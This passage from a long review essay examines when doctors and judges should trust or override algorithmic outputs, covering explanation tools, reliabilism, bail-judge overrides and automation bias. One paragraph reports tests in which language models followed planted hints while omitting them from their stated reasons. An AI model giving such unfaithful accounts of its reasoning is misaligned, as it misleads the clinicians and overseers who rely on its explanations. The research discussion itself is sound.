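That is a serious objection to some ways of examining reasons, but other checks don't rely on either side's disputed reasoning. The dermatologist can crop the ink out of the photograph and run the classifier again without considering the border. She can ask a nurse to count how many of the marked moles in the clinic's files proved benign. She can confirm that the photograph belongs to this patient and that someone has tested the software with this camera. A colleague convinced that the mole was malignant would do each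 check the same way and get the same result, which is a good practical test of a check's independence.

It can be hard to tell whether an objection relies on the disputed belief. If the doctors in the pneumonia project had said that the rule must be wrong because asthma is dangerous, they would have been using that belief to reject the rule. Instead they suggested how the pattern had got into the data, and anyone could test their suggestion by looking up how many asthmatic patients had gone to intensive care. A high number would be a reason not to rely on the rule when deciding whom to admit, but the doctors would need other evidence to show that asthma is dangerous.

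In the knee study, the standard grade was itself in question, so rejecting the network's predictions for departing from it would have been circular. The patients' reports of pain provided a test that depended on neither the grade nor the network.

The dermatologist should check her own answer in a similar way. She can ask whether the referring doctor's letter had described the mole as harmless before she looked at it, and check the clinic's records for how often moles with smooth borders and even colour have proved malignant. She could also have a colleague slip a mirrored copy of the photograph among next week's cases to see whether she gives the same answer twice.

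These checks will often find nothing wrong, which is also evidence about whether the algorithm is right. Suppose they reveal a fault in 30 per cent of the algorithm's wrong answers and 5 per cent of its right ones. After a disagreement in the thousand cases, the chance that the algorithm is right falls from 69 per cent to 27 per cent if the expert finds a fault, and rises to 75 per cent if she finds none. An expert who trusts the algorithm less when it fails a check, but doesn't trust it more when it passes, will end up favouring herself even if every check was fair.

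## Whether an algorithm's reasons can be examined

The dermatologist can't check the classifier's reasons unless somebody first finds out what they are. Developers have built many tools for this, known as explainable AI. Most analyse a single output after the classifier has produced it, without changing the classifier. Some philosophers think she doesn't need these tools, because a good enough track record justifies believing an output even if nobody knows the reasons for it.

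### Heat maps and feature attributions

A heat map is a coloured layer over a photograph that marks the parts with the most influence on the score. One way to make one is to calculate, for every pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel were slightly lighter or darker. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiographs, used a black-and-white version so that readers could see whether an output depended on the right part of the image. If the map of the mole were brightest over a ruler at the edge of the photograph, the dermatologist would have good reason to distrust the score of 0.9.

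The map is less helpful if the brightest area is the mole itself. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, objects that these maps show clinicians where to look but not what to see. If the lower edge of the mole lights up, the network may have responded to an irregular border, a blue-grey veil or a scar, any of which could produce the same bright patch.

*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* gives an example from genetics, where clinicians look for signs of inherited syndromes in photographs of faces. For a patient with Noonan syndrome, the heat map highlighted the eyes. A medical expert explained that this drew attention to their downward slant, a classic sign of the syndrome. Someone without the expert's training would have learned from the map only that the eyes mattered, not that their slant was a sign of Noonan syndrome.

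Feature attributions do a similar job for the entries in a patient's record, by dividing the score among them. Suppose a program estimates the risk of kidney failure from two facts, the patient's age and the level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly:

| Information about the patient | Estimated risk |
| --- | --- |
| Neither fact (the average patient) | 10% |
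| Aged 80 | 20% |
| High creatinine | 25% |
| Aged 80 with high creatinine | 45% |

A common method called SHAP adds the facts about a patient to the prediction in every possible order and averages the effect of each fact. Age adds 10 percentage points to this patient's risk if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is 15. Creatinine adds 15 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so its share is 20. The two shares add up to 35 points, which is the difference between this patient's risk and the average patient's.

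A physician who sees these shares knows which indicators raised the estimate and by how much, but not why high creatinine suggests kidney failure in this patient. The antibiotic trimethoprim can raise creatinine without harming the kidneys. If the program has no information about drugs, creatinine gets the same 20 points whether the patient's kidneys are failing or he is taking trimethoprim. The shares also don't show that 10 of the 35 points arise only when both indicators are present, because the method splits those points equally between them.

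Counterfactual explanations, which Grote also describes, show how the output would change if the input were different. In this example, the estimate would fall from 45 to 20 per cent if the patient's creatinine were average. This describes how the program behaves and doesn't show that lowering his creatinine would protect his kidneys.

An explanation can also be wrong about which indicators an algorithm used. Grote describes how Julius Adebayo and colleagues made heat maps for a trained network and for an untrained one with random weights. They also compared maps for a normally trained network with maps for one trained on shuffled labels. The maps often barely differed. If a map looks the same for a network that has learned nothing, it can't be showing what the trained network has learned. Other researchers repeated the test on medical software with similar results.

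Durán and Jongsma (2021) raise a more general objection in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* The tool that explains the classifier is itself an algorithm that the physician can't follow, so it replaces one opaque system with another. This objection isn't enough to rule out such tools, because researchers can test them without following their workings, as Adebayo and colleagues did. A clinic could also cover the highlighted part of the photograph and see whether the score drops. Durán and Jongsma themselves think we can believe the output of an opaque algorithm if it is reliable, and the same should hold for an opaque explanation tool. Many heat maps have failed such tests, which is a stronger objection to them than their opacity.

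### Similar past cases

Software can show the dermatologist similar past cases instead of highlighting indicators. For the mole on the shoulder, it might display the ten stored photographs that the network represents most similarly, along with their biopsy results. If nine of the ten were melanomas, she would have a rough idea of how often moles like this one are malignant, which a heat map can't give her. She could also judge from the photographs whether the resemblance is relevant.

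But the network determines which moles count as similar. The ten might share a feature that she can't see, or one that doesn't matter, such as having been photographed with the same camera. Ten cases are also very few. Even if they were a random sample of the relevant moles, nine melanomas out of ten would be compatible with a true share of about 55 per cent to almost 100 per cent.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations. In several, explanations that used similar cases or familiar clinical concepts were associated with better results on objective measures and better impressions of the software. Heat maps and other attributions more often improved clinicians' impressions, but their effects on decisions were less clear. Ud Din and colleagues call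 this research methodologically fragile. At the last stage of selection, they rejected 90 papers because no health professionals had evaluated the explanations.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), however, reports an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the image in front of them than with comparisons to typical examples. It would therefore be premature for a clinic to choose software just because it displays similar cases.

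### Whether explanations help experts reject wrong outputs

An explanation can improve an expert's accuracy without helping her recognise mistakes. In the thousand cases, the expert and the algorithm disagree 260 times, and the algorithm is right in 180 of those. Suppose attractive explanations persuade her to switch in half of the disagreements, regardless of who is right. She corrects 90 of her own errors and adopts 40 of the algorithm's errors, so her correct answers rise from 800 to 850. To find out whether explanations do more than persuade, researchers have to measure how often experts switch when the algorithm is right and, separately, how often they switch when it is wrong.

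Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested explanations in the terms dermatologists use. Their software marked a region of the mole and named a visual characteristic there. Each of 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 moles, half of them melanomas, first with the software's diagnosis alone and later with the explanation as well. Average accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent. Individual accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

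Some of the gain may have come from practice rather than the explanations, because the dermatologists always saw the moles without explanations first and then saw the same pictures again. They also agreed with the software slightly more often in the second round, in 87.4 per cent of the cases with eye-tracking data, up from 85.5. The overall accuracy figures don't show whether they got better at rejecting the software's mistakes.

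The network also computed the diagnosis and the characteristics in separate output layers. The dermatologists could check whether the characteristic it identified was present, but that characteristic had not necessarily produced the diagnosis.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that added written explanations to an AI's advice and measured responses to correct and wrong advice separately. The explanations helped participants follow correct advice, which they did in 69.9 per cent of trials without explanations and 74.6 per cent with them. There was no sign that the explanations helped participants override wrong advice, which they did in 40.0 per cent of trials without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference small enough to be chance.

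Clinicians can miss a systematic fault in an algorithm even when they are given an explanation of its output. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. When the software was biased and came with explanations, their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. The drop reflects the combined effect of the biased output and the explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations made things worse.

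*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that almost every type of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give to an AI's advice, without necessarily making them better at telling good advice from bad. The effect depends on the user. In dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, explanations made lay people rely too heavily on the software, while experienced physicians were more resistant to wrong advice. A 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues, cited in *Assessing the Real-World Utility*, found that explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit.

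*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have asked too narrow a question. In the study, 25 physicians thought aloud about patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while using several kinds of AI-generated information. Some of it helped them consider an alternative or resolve a contradiction, benefits that would not show up in a count of accepted and rejected recommendations. This is a good reason to keep developing such tools, but a dermatologist deciding whether to believe a score of 0.9 still needs to know whether the explanation would have looked different if the score had been wrong.

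### Reasons in words

A language model can give written reasons with its diagnosis, for example that a mole is probably a melanoma because its border is irregular and it has grown since the spring. Unlike a heat map, these reasons connect the indicators to the answer, and they read like a colleague's. But the model generates them word by word, like any other text, and nothing guarantees that they describe what led to the diagnosis. Some models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps can influence the answer, since the model processes them as it continues, but they can also leave out something that influenced it more.

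An algorithm's stated reasons are called faithful if they match what produced its answer. Researchers can test this by planting a hint. Suppose a model classifies 100 moles as benign. The researchers then add a line to each file saying that the referring doctor suspects melanoma, and the model changes 40 of its answers. If its stated reasons mention the doctor's suspicion in only 10 of those 40 cases, they leave out a decisive influence in the other 30. In tests of this kind on general exam questions, models have often followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasons. Those results don't show how often this would happen with patients' records.

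People's explanations aren't always faithful in this sense either. A dermatologist who has read the referral letter may sincerely attribute her diagnosis to the lesion's border when the letter influenced her more. But her colleagues can question her and ask her to look again without the letter. They can question a language model too, but its reply is also generated text and may be no more faithful than its first explanation. Removing the line from the file and running the model again is a better test.

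Some systems cite sources for their answers, which gives the physician something outside the model to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built one called CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers with links to the passages it retrieved. They warn that such an answer may not reflect the passages even when the citations look relevant. Three physicians each rated CORA's citations for 192 dermatology questions. By majority vote, at least one citation supported the answer for 80 per cent of the questions, but only 61 per cent of the individual citations supported the answer.

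### Checking a stated reason as an argument

A physician can check whether a stated reason is a good argument without knowing whether the model used it to reach its answer. If the model diagnoses melanoma and cites an irregular border and a guideline, she can check whether the border is irregular, whether an earlier shaving could explain it, and whether the guideline covers patients like this one. If the model's claims are true and together make melanoma likely, they are evidence of melanoma however the model reached its diagnosis.

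A bad argument is harder to interpret, because the answer may still be right for reasons the model didn't state. If the guideline doesn't contain what the model attributed to it, the physician should disregard that argument. She can still give some weight to the model's record, but should expect the model to be less accurate when its arguments are bad. CORA answered 92.9 per cent of the questions correctly when at least one citation supported its answer and 65.8 per cent when none did.

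Chanda and colleagues also tested how physicians used this information. Forty-six of them each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw CORA's answer and citations, rated the citations and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. These are the decisions in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both:

| Physician's rating of the citations | CORA right | Physician adopted its answer | Physician right | Physician kept her answer |
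| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one supportive | 121 | 93 | 23 | 8 |
| None supportive | 50 | 17 | 25 | 23 |

When CORA was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. A citation that appears to support a wrong answer may therefore be dangerous. But the numbers are small, and the citations were not randomly assigned. The wrong answers with supportive-looking citations may have been more plausible to begin with, and physicians already persuaded by an answer may have rated its citations more generously.

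The table also suggests that physicians trusted CORA too little when no citation looked supportive. CORA was still right in 50 of those 75 cases, but physicians adopted its correct answer in only 17 of the 50. The lack of support was a reason to trust CORA less, but on these figures it wasn't enough to prefer the physician's answer. Across all 219 cases, physicians ended up with the right answer 141 times, and would have done so 171 times if they had always adopted CORA's.

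These results don't justify always following CORA with real patients. The study used questions from public medical benchmarks, some of which the language model may have seen in training. On open-ended questions about more recent case reports, a version of CORA using a model from the same family was right only 62 per cent of the time. Those questions were also harder in other ways, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the benchmark result, but a physician who deferred to CORA because of that result could find it wrong much more often than expected.

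### Believing an output without its reasons

If explanations are often unfaithful and seldom help experts find mistakes, it may be better to do without them. Durán and Jongsma defend computational reliabilism, the view that a physician is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, medical staff can justifiably believe that a chemotherapy dose is right because a reliable program calculated it, even if they can't follow the calculation. People believe what they see on a clear day for much the same reason, without knowing how their visual system works.

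To show that an algorithm is reliable, Durán and Jongsma rely on four reliability indicators:

| Reliability indicator | What it would involve for the mole classifier |
| --- | --- |
| Verification and validation | Comparing the program's calculations with known solutions and its diagnoses with biopsies |
| Robustness analysis | Checking that a rotated photograph or a slightly different network gives the same diagnosis |
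| History of successful and failed use | Recording how the classifier has performed in other clinics |
| Expert knowledge | Having dermatologists and developers assess how it was built and what it is fit for |

They would count transparency, where it is available, as a further indicator of reliability, but they don't think it is enough by itself. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) adds public scrutiny, such as clinical trials and attempts by other researchers to replicate the results.

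The view fits medical practice well. Grote attributes a related argument to Alex John London, who points out that physicians prescribe drugs they don't fully understand because trials have shown the drugs to be effective. London thinks software should meet the same standard. Durán and Jongsma note that physicians also take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they can't fully explain.

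Durán and Jongsma don't think a justified belief is enough to decide what to do. Physicians who all believe that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection can still disagree about whether to give antibiotics immediately or wait for symptoms.

Grote objects to the comparison with drugs because he thinks software fails more easily in a new place. A drug that works in one hospital will usually work in the next, but a classifier may not, even in the same city. He mentions a program for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but couldn't grade many of the images taken at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Reliabilists can reply that a clinic should validate software on its own patients, and Durán and Jongsma themselves stress that reliability varies between institutions. Establishing reliability therefore takes more work than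 one large trial would suggest.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that the reliability of a belief based on a program's output depends on the person as well as the program. They imagine a rescue robot whose screen shows "door, 100%". A novice may take this as proof that there is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The physicians using CORA are another example. The figures imply that CORA's own answers were right 87.5 per cent of the time, but the physicians who could see them were right only 82.6 per cent of the time. Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required level of reliability should depend on the moral stakes. A classifier might then be reliable enough for deciding whom a dermatologist sees first, but not for sending patients home.

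### Rare gross errors

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, challenged reliabilism by pointing to errors that are too rare to affect an algorithm's record but too serious to ignore. Durán illustrates the challenge with a face-recognition program that has always identified the right suspects and then identifies an innocent person. On Humphreys's view, a single mistake this serious can be reason enough to stop regarding the program as reliable.

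The challenge is strongest when no competent judge would make the error. Suppose a classifier with a long, good record returns 0.99 for melanoma on a photograph of a shirt button. One more error barely changes that record, but the dermatologist may reasonably wonder whether the classifier has been detecting melanoma at all.

Durán takes the challenge seriously but denies that every gross error discredits the algorithm. He asks what caused the error and gives a different remedy for each cause:

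| Cause | Example | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random fault | A calculation goes wrong once | Run the program again, and look for a systematic fault if the error recurs |
| Indicator that holds only in some conditions | Developers tested face recognition on bare faces, and people now wear masks | Suspend trust until the old conditions return or the developers adapt the program |
| Incorrect indicator | A program claims to recognise criminals by their faces, with about 95 per cent accuracy as its only support | Adopt a better indicator, such as agreement with research on the causes of crime |
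| Missing indicator | NarxCare, a program that scores the risk of drug misuse, flags a patient because her pets' prescriptions are in her name | Let physicians and researchers debate the output and check it against her history |

This is a sensible way to respond to a known error. Physicians occasionally make terrible mistakes too, and their colleagues ask what went wrong before deciding whether to stop trusting them. But rerunning an ordinary image classifier would reveal little beyond a temporary hardware fault, because it returns the same score for the same photograph whether that score is right or wrong. Durán concedes that rerunning isn't always possible, as when a software error destroyed the Ariane 5 rocket about 37 seconds after launch.

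His remedies also begin only once somebody has recognised the output as an error. In the mole case, the dermatologist disagrees with a score of 0.9 but doesn't yet know whether it is an error.

### The same record behind every output

Suppose the classifier has excellent reliability indicators and is right about 900 of 1,000 moles. The same validation, robustness checks and history support all 1,000 outputs, including the 100 wrong ones. They justify about 90 per cent confidence in an output if nothing else is known, but they can't show which outputs are wrong. Grote makes a similar point by comparing overall accuracy with the average effect in a drug trial, which doesn't settle whether a particular patient will benefit.

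A reliabilist can judge the algorithm by its record in a narrower set of cases. If the expert in the thousand cases disagrees with the algorithm, its record in disputed cases reduces the appropriate confidence from 90 to 69 per cent. A clinic could narrow the record further, to disputed moles that another doctor had shaved. That record might cover only a dozen cases, and it would still support every output in the group equally. Deciding to separate cases by shaving rather than by day of the week also requires some idea of why an irregular border normally suggests melanoma and why it might not after shaving.

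Durán comes close to accepting this limit. He says that checking every output would defeat the purpose of using algorithms, but that a critical output, such as the flag on the NarxCare patient, needs further scrutiny. In her case, that meant looking at her history and discovering that some of the prescriptions were for her pets. Anyone who knew that the program counted prescriptions in her name, and that some of them were no sign of drug misuse, could see the mistake without understanding the whole program.

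## Whether experts know when to override

Whether the dermatologist should be allowed to override the classifier depends partly on whether she can tell which of its outputs are wrong, since its overall record can't show this. Researchers have tested this ability in judges, radiologists and general practitioners, often by comparing their decisions with what would have happened if they had always followed the algorithm.

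### Rejecting right outputs and accepting wrong ones

An expert can reject an output that was right or accept one that was wrong. A tendency towards the first error is called algorithm aversion, and a tendency towards the second is called automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites research on algorithm aversion in which people avoided or overrode an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it still outperformed them.

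An accuracy figure doesn't reveal which error an expert tends to make. In the thousand cases, the expert and the algorithm disagree 260 times, and the algorithm is right in 180 of those. Here are two experts with the same unaided record who respond to the disagreements differently:

| | Right outputs accepted (of 180) | Own right answers kept (of 80) | Correct answers (of 1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
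| Sceptical expert | 90 | 72 | 882 |
| Trusting expert | 162 | 0 | 882 |

Both experts get more right than the 800 they would have managed alone, but fewer than the algorithm's 900. The sceptical expert would improve by trusting the algorithm more. The trusting expert never catches a mistake, so a clinic that encouraged her to trust it more could add at most 18 correct answers to her 882.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

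The most detailed evidence on real overrides comes from bail hearings. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies decisions made from October 2016 onwards in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. For each defendant, judges there receive a recommendation to release or detain and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. By law, they may consider only these two risks. They often override the recommendation.

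A judge could override the tool because she wants to release fewer people, even if she agrees with it about who is riskiest. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or are arrested again. At the same rate, the algorithm would release the 70 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If only 12 of those would have done so, the judge chose worse than the algorithm. A strict judge who followed the algorithm's ranking would do as well as the algorithm.

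Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But the city assigns judges to defendants more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar people. Angelova and colleagues looked at how misconduct among defendants with low scores changed as judges became more lenient, and extended that trend to estimate what would happen if everyone with those scores were released. The results depend heavily on this step, because with no assumptions about the jailed defendants, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98 per cent. But extending the trend in several different ways gave similar results.

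The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an estimated 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent would have done better by overriding at random.

The better judges had about as many years of experience as the others and similar political affiliations. They overrode the tool about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked much the same on paper. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but that was the only notable difference in background. A judge therefore can't conclude from her seniority that she is one of the 10 per cent.

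The two groups seem to differ in how they use information that the algorithm doesn't have. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that imitated each group by predicting its decisions from the recorded facts alone, without the judges' private information. The better judges outperformed their imitation, so whatever else they had noticed was helping them, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail. Weaker judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

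Many of these judges probably thought they had found something like Meehl's broken leg, and most were wrong. But the 10 per cent show that a person can improve on a tool by overriding it. A city would lose their contribution if it abolished overrides, but would get more misconduct overall if it let every judge override freely.

The study also describes mixed evidence from other occupations. Managers who often overrode a hiring test hired worse employees, and most departures from guidelines on treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But physicians and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do, which may reflect expertise.

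Overrides also depend on what the judge risks by making them. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an explicit recommendation in only some cases. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that decisions changed even where the algorithm's predictions didn't. The judges had learned nothing new about the defendant, but a recommendation may have made leniency easier to defend.

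Public scrutiny doesn't seem to make judges better at choosing when to override. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges soon returned to their earlier behavior, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

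### Why a better algorithm may not help

Researchers can control what an expert knows more closely in an experiment than in a courtroom. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. They saw some X-rays alone, some with an algorithm's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. A panel of five chest specialists supplied the reference diagnoses. The algorithm, which had only the X-rays, was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists.

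The algorithm's predictions didn't improve the radiologists' average performance, whereas the clinical history did. The radiologists took the predictions into account, as their estimates moved towards them. They did better with the predictions when the algorithm was very confident and worse when it was uncertain. The predictions also improved the diagnoses the radiologists were unsure about and worsened those they were confident about.

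Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist combines the two sources:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(weight of the algorithm's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

The weight of the evidence is the factor by which the algorithm's output should multiply the odds of disease. In an ideal combination, *b* (how much the radiologist relies on the algorithm) and *d* (how much they rely on their own reading) both equal 1, and the weight of the evidence allows for anything the radiologist has already seen in the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists departed from this ideal in two ways. The radiologists relied too little on the algorithm compared with their own reading (*b* was smaller than *d*), which the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated the algorithm's output as independent of their reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

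Take a radiologist who puts the chance of a collapsed lung at 20 per cent, or odds of 1:4. On its own, the algorithm's output would multiply the odds by 9, but because she has already taken in much of the same evidence, it should only double them:

| How she combines the two | Chance of disease |
| --- | --- |
| Allows for the overlap and weighs the output correctly | 33% |
| Ignores the overlap | 69% |
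| Ignores the overlap and halves the output's weight (*b* = 0.5) | 43% |

If treatment makes sense above 40 per cent, then without the algorithm she would have correctly left the patient untreated, but she now treats him because of it. Counting the same evidence twice can move a radiologist's estimate too far. If her only fault were giving the algorithm too little weight, her estimate would move in the right direction but not far enough, so on average the algorithm could only help her.

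Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should diagnose which patients, given these mistakes and the cost of radiologists' time. For most patients, the best choice was either a radiologist alone or the algorithm alone. An assisted radiologist would be the best choice far more often if she combined the evidence correctly. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to assume that an expert with an algorithm will be at least as good as either alone, though it isn't an argument against giving experts algorithms in general.

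Agarwal and colleagues first released the paper in 2023, and the program they tested dates from 2019. Their finding agrees with a larger body of research. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The losses appeared in decision tasks, like those discussed here. A combination can do worse than the AI alone and still beat the person alone, as both experts with 882 correct answers do.

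Later studies of actual practice and newer software change this picture only a little. In the 2025 German screening study, alerts that contradicted a radiologist's first reading led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Experts will sometimes accept a correct output that contradicts them, at least when they have judged first and the software rarely interrupts them. But the radiologists also rejected many alerts, and nobody can tell whether they rejected the right ones until someone follows up those women. The physicians who used CORA in 2026 had a much more capable system than the 2019 program, but in disputed cases they still got fewer answers right than if they had always followed it. However, that experiment used exam-style questions, so the physicians had no patient to learn from.

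### Following wrong advice

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether physicians would accept wrong advice by deliberately giving them some. 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine each diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays and short case notes. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong for two of the eight patients. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants saw it labelled as the output of an AI system and others as the opinion of an experienced radiologist.

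The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when it was labelled as coming from AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnostic accuracy. They didn't act on the aversion to algorithms they expressed, so a hospital can't find out how its physicians use software just by asking what they think of it.

Both groups did much worse when the advice was wrong:

| Diagnoses in the two cases with wrong advice | Radiologists | Other physicians |
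| --- | --- | --- |
| Both wrong | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| One wrong (the remainder) | 44.2% | 41.0% |
| Both right | 28.3% | 17.3% |

By this count, radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis in about half of the cases with wrong advice, and the other physicians in about 62 per cent. Gaube and colleagues call the physicians in the first row "susceptible" and those in the last row "critical". But if every radiologist had an even chance of being misled each time, 25 per cent would be wrong twice and 25 per cent right twice, which is close to what happened. The figures are therefore weak evidence that some radiologists are reliably better than others at spotting bad advice. No one in the experiment diagnosed patients without advice, so some of these mistakes might have happened anyway.

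The physicians were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones. This is mildly encouraging, because a physician who felt unsure could have looked at the X-ray again. But the physicians received the advice before forming an opinion, which may have led them to look for signs that fitted it. Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, the physician judges first, so she would at least have her own diagnosis to compare with the output.

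Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when a physician follows bad advice because she hasn't looked at the evidence against it, and strong automation bias when she has looked but trusts the advice more. Suppose software scores a lesion under a fingernail, and a note in the file warns that nobody has tested the software on nails. A dermatologist who accepts the score without opening the file shows weak bias, while one who reads the note and accepts the score anyway shows strong bias. Both definitions require the contrary evidence to be available, and they exclude mistakes by people whose workload gave them no reasonable chance to check.

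An expert using an automated system can act on a wrong output or fail to act because the system raised no alarm. In a 1992 flight simulator study, an automated checklist told pilots with an engine fire to shut down the engine that wasn't burning. Three-quarters of them did, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. Only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. A pilot might also miss a drift in altitude because the autopilot gives no warning.

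Jovchevski and colleagues think weak automation bias is plausibly a form of negligence. They object to strong automation bias mainly because it interferes with a person's autonomy and with the duty to exercise human judgement when much is at stake. But accepting an output despite contrary evidence isn't always a bias. The expert in the thousand cases who always defers will knowingly give up 80 right answers, yet she will still be right more often than if she had kept all her own. Jovchevski and colleagues do describe strong bias as an unwarranted transfer of trust, but whether trust was warranted depends on the system's record in such disputes, which one bad outcome doesn't establish.

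The distinction helps in choosing a remedy. A clinic could reduce weak automation bias by putting the note about fingernails next to the score. This wouldn't help a dermatologist who had already read the note, since she needs to understand how little evidence the score provides about a nail. Jovchevski and colleagues propose adding friction through "reflection machines" and defeaters, which are meant to make the user think critically before accepting an output. Such tools need testing on right outputs as well as wrong ones. If friction made the trusting expert reject 30 more of the algorithm's wrong outputs but also 50 more of its right ones, she would get 862 answers right instead of 882.

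### Discounting a score that contradicts you

Research on advice usually finds the opposite fault, that people stay too close to their own first estimate. Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

If a doctor puts a patient's risk of cancer at 10 per cent, sees a score of 30 per cent and changes her estimate to 20, the weight she gives the score is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 10 and 1 if she had moved to 30. In many experiments, often with students answering questions of little importance, the average weight has been well below 0.5.

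Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, asked 157 English general practitioners to estimate the risk of bowel cancer for 20 imaginary patients. After each estimate, the doctors saw the result of QCancer, an established risk calculator, without being told its name, and could revise their own figure. On average, they moved slightly more than halfway towards the calculator's figure (a weight of advice of 0.54).

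That average describes few of the individual responses. In 29.0 per cent of them the doctor kept her own estimate, and in 27.2 per cent she adopted the calculator's figure. Only 12 per cent ended up near the middle, as the equal weight view recommends.

Doctors moved their estimates further towards the calculator's when the gap between the two was larger, though by less for each extra point. Those who were more certain of their first estimate moved less. This would be sensible if the more certain estimates were more accurate, but the analysis doesn't establish that. Half of the doctors had read how researchers developed and tested the calculator, including that it gave cancer patients a higher score than other patients about 90 per cent of the time. This made no detectable difference to how far they moved.

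The same doctors also said how likely they were to refer each patient urgently. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022) report in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* that this inclination changed 26 per cent of the time after the doctors saw the score, but the decision switched entirely only 3 per cent of the time. Switches may have been rare partly because English guidance recommends referral at a risk of 3 per cent. A doctor who lowers her estimate from 20 per cent to 8 has accepted most of the advice and should still refer the patient. The decisions became more consistent with the 3 per cent threshold, and doctors were more willing to change them when they had underestimated the risk than when they had overestimated it.

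These studies measured improvement by how close the doctors came to the calculator's estimates, not by what happened to real patients. Apart from incidental details such as who had come with the patient, the descriptions included only facts that QCancer uses. The doctors therefore had almost no relevant information that the calculator lacked, so keeping their own estimates seems hard to justify. In a surgery, where the doctor can see the patient, keeping their own estimate might sometimes be right. The doctors' first estimates moved closer to the calculator's as they worked through the patients, so such software might also be useful for training.

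### Testing for knowledge that the algorithm lacks

An expert can be less accurate than an algorithm and still have information that the algorithm lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur et al., 2023) describes a test for this. The test groups cases with identical algorithm inputs, then checks whether the expert's judgements are still related to the outcomes within each group. If they are, the expert must be using something that isn't in the algorithm's data.

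Suppose 100 emergency patients all have the same risk score, and 20 of them turn out to need hospital treatment. The score can't help anyone choose among them. A physician sends 60 home and admits 40:

| | Needed treatment | Didn't need it | Share who needed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admitted | 14 | 26 | 35% |
| Sent home | 6 | 54 | 10% |

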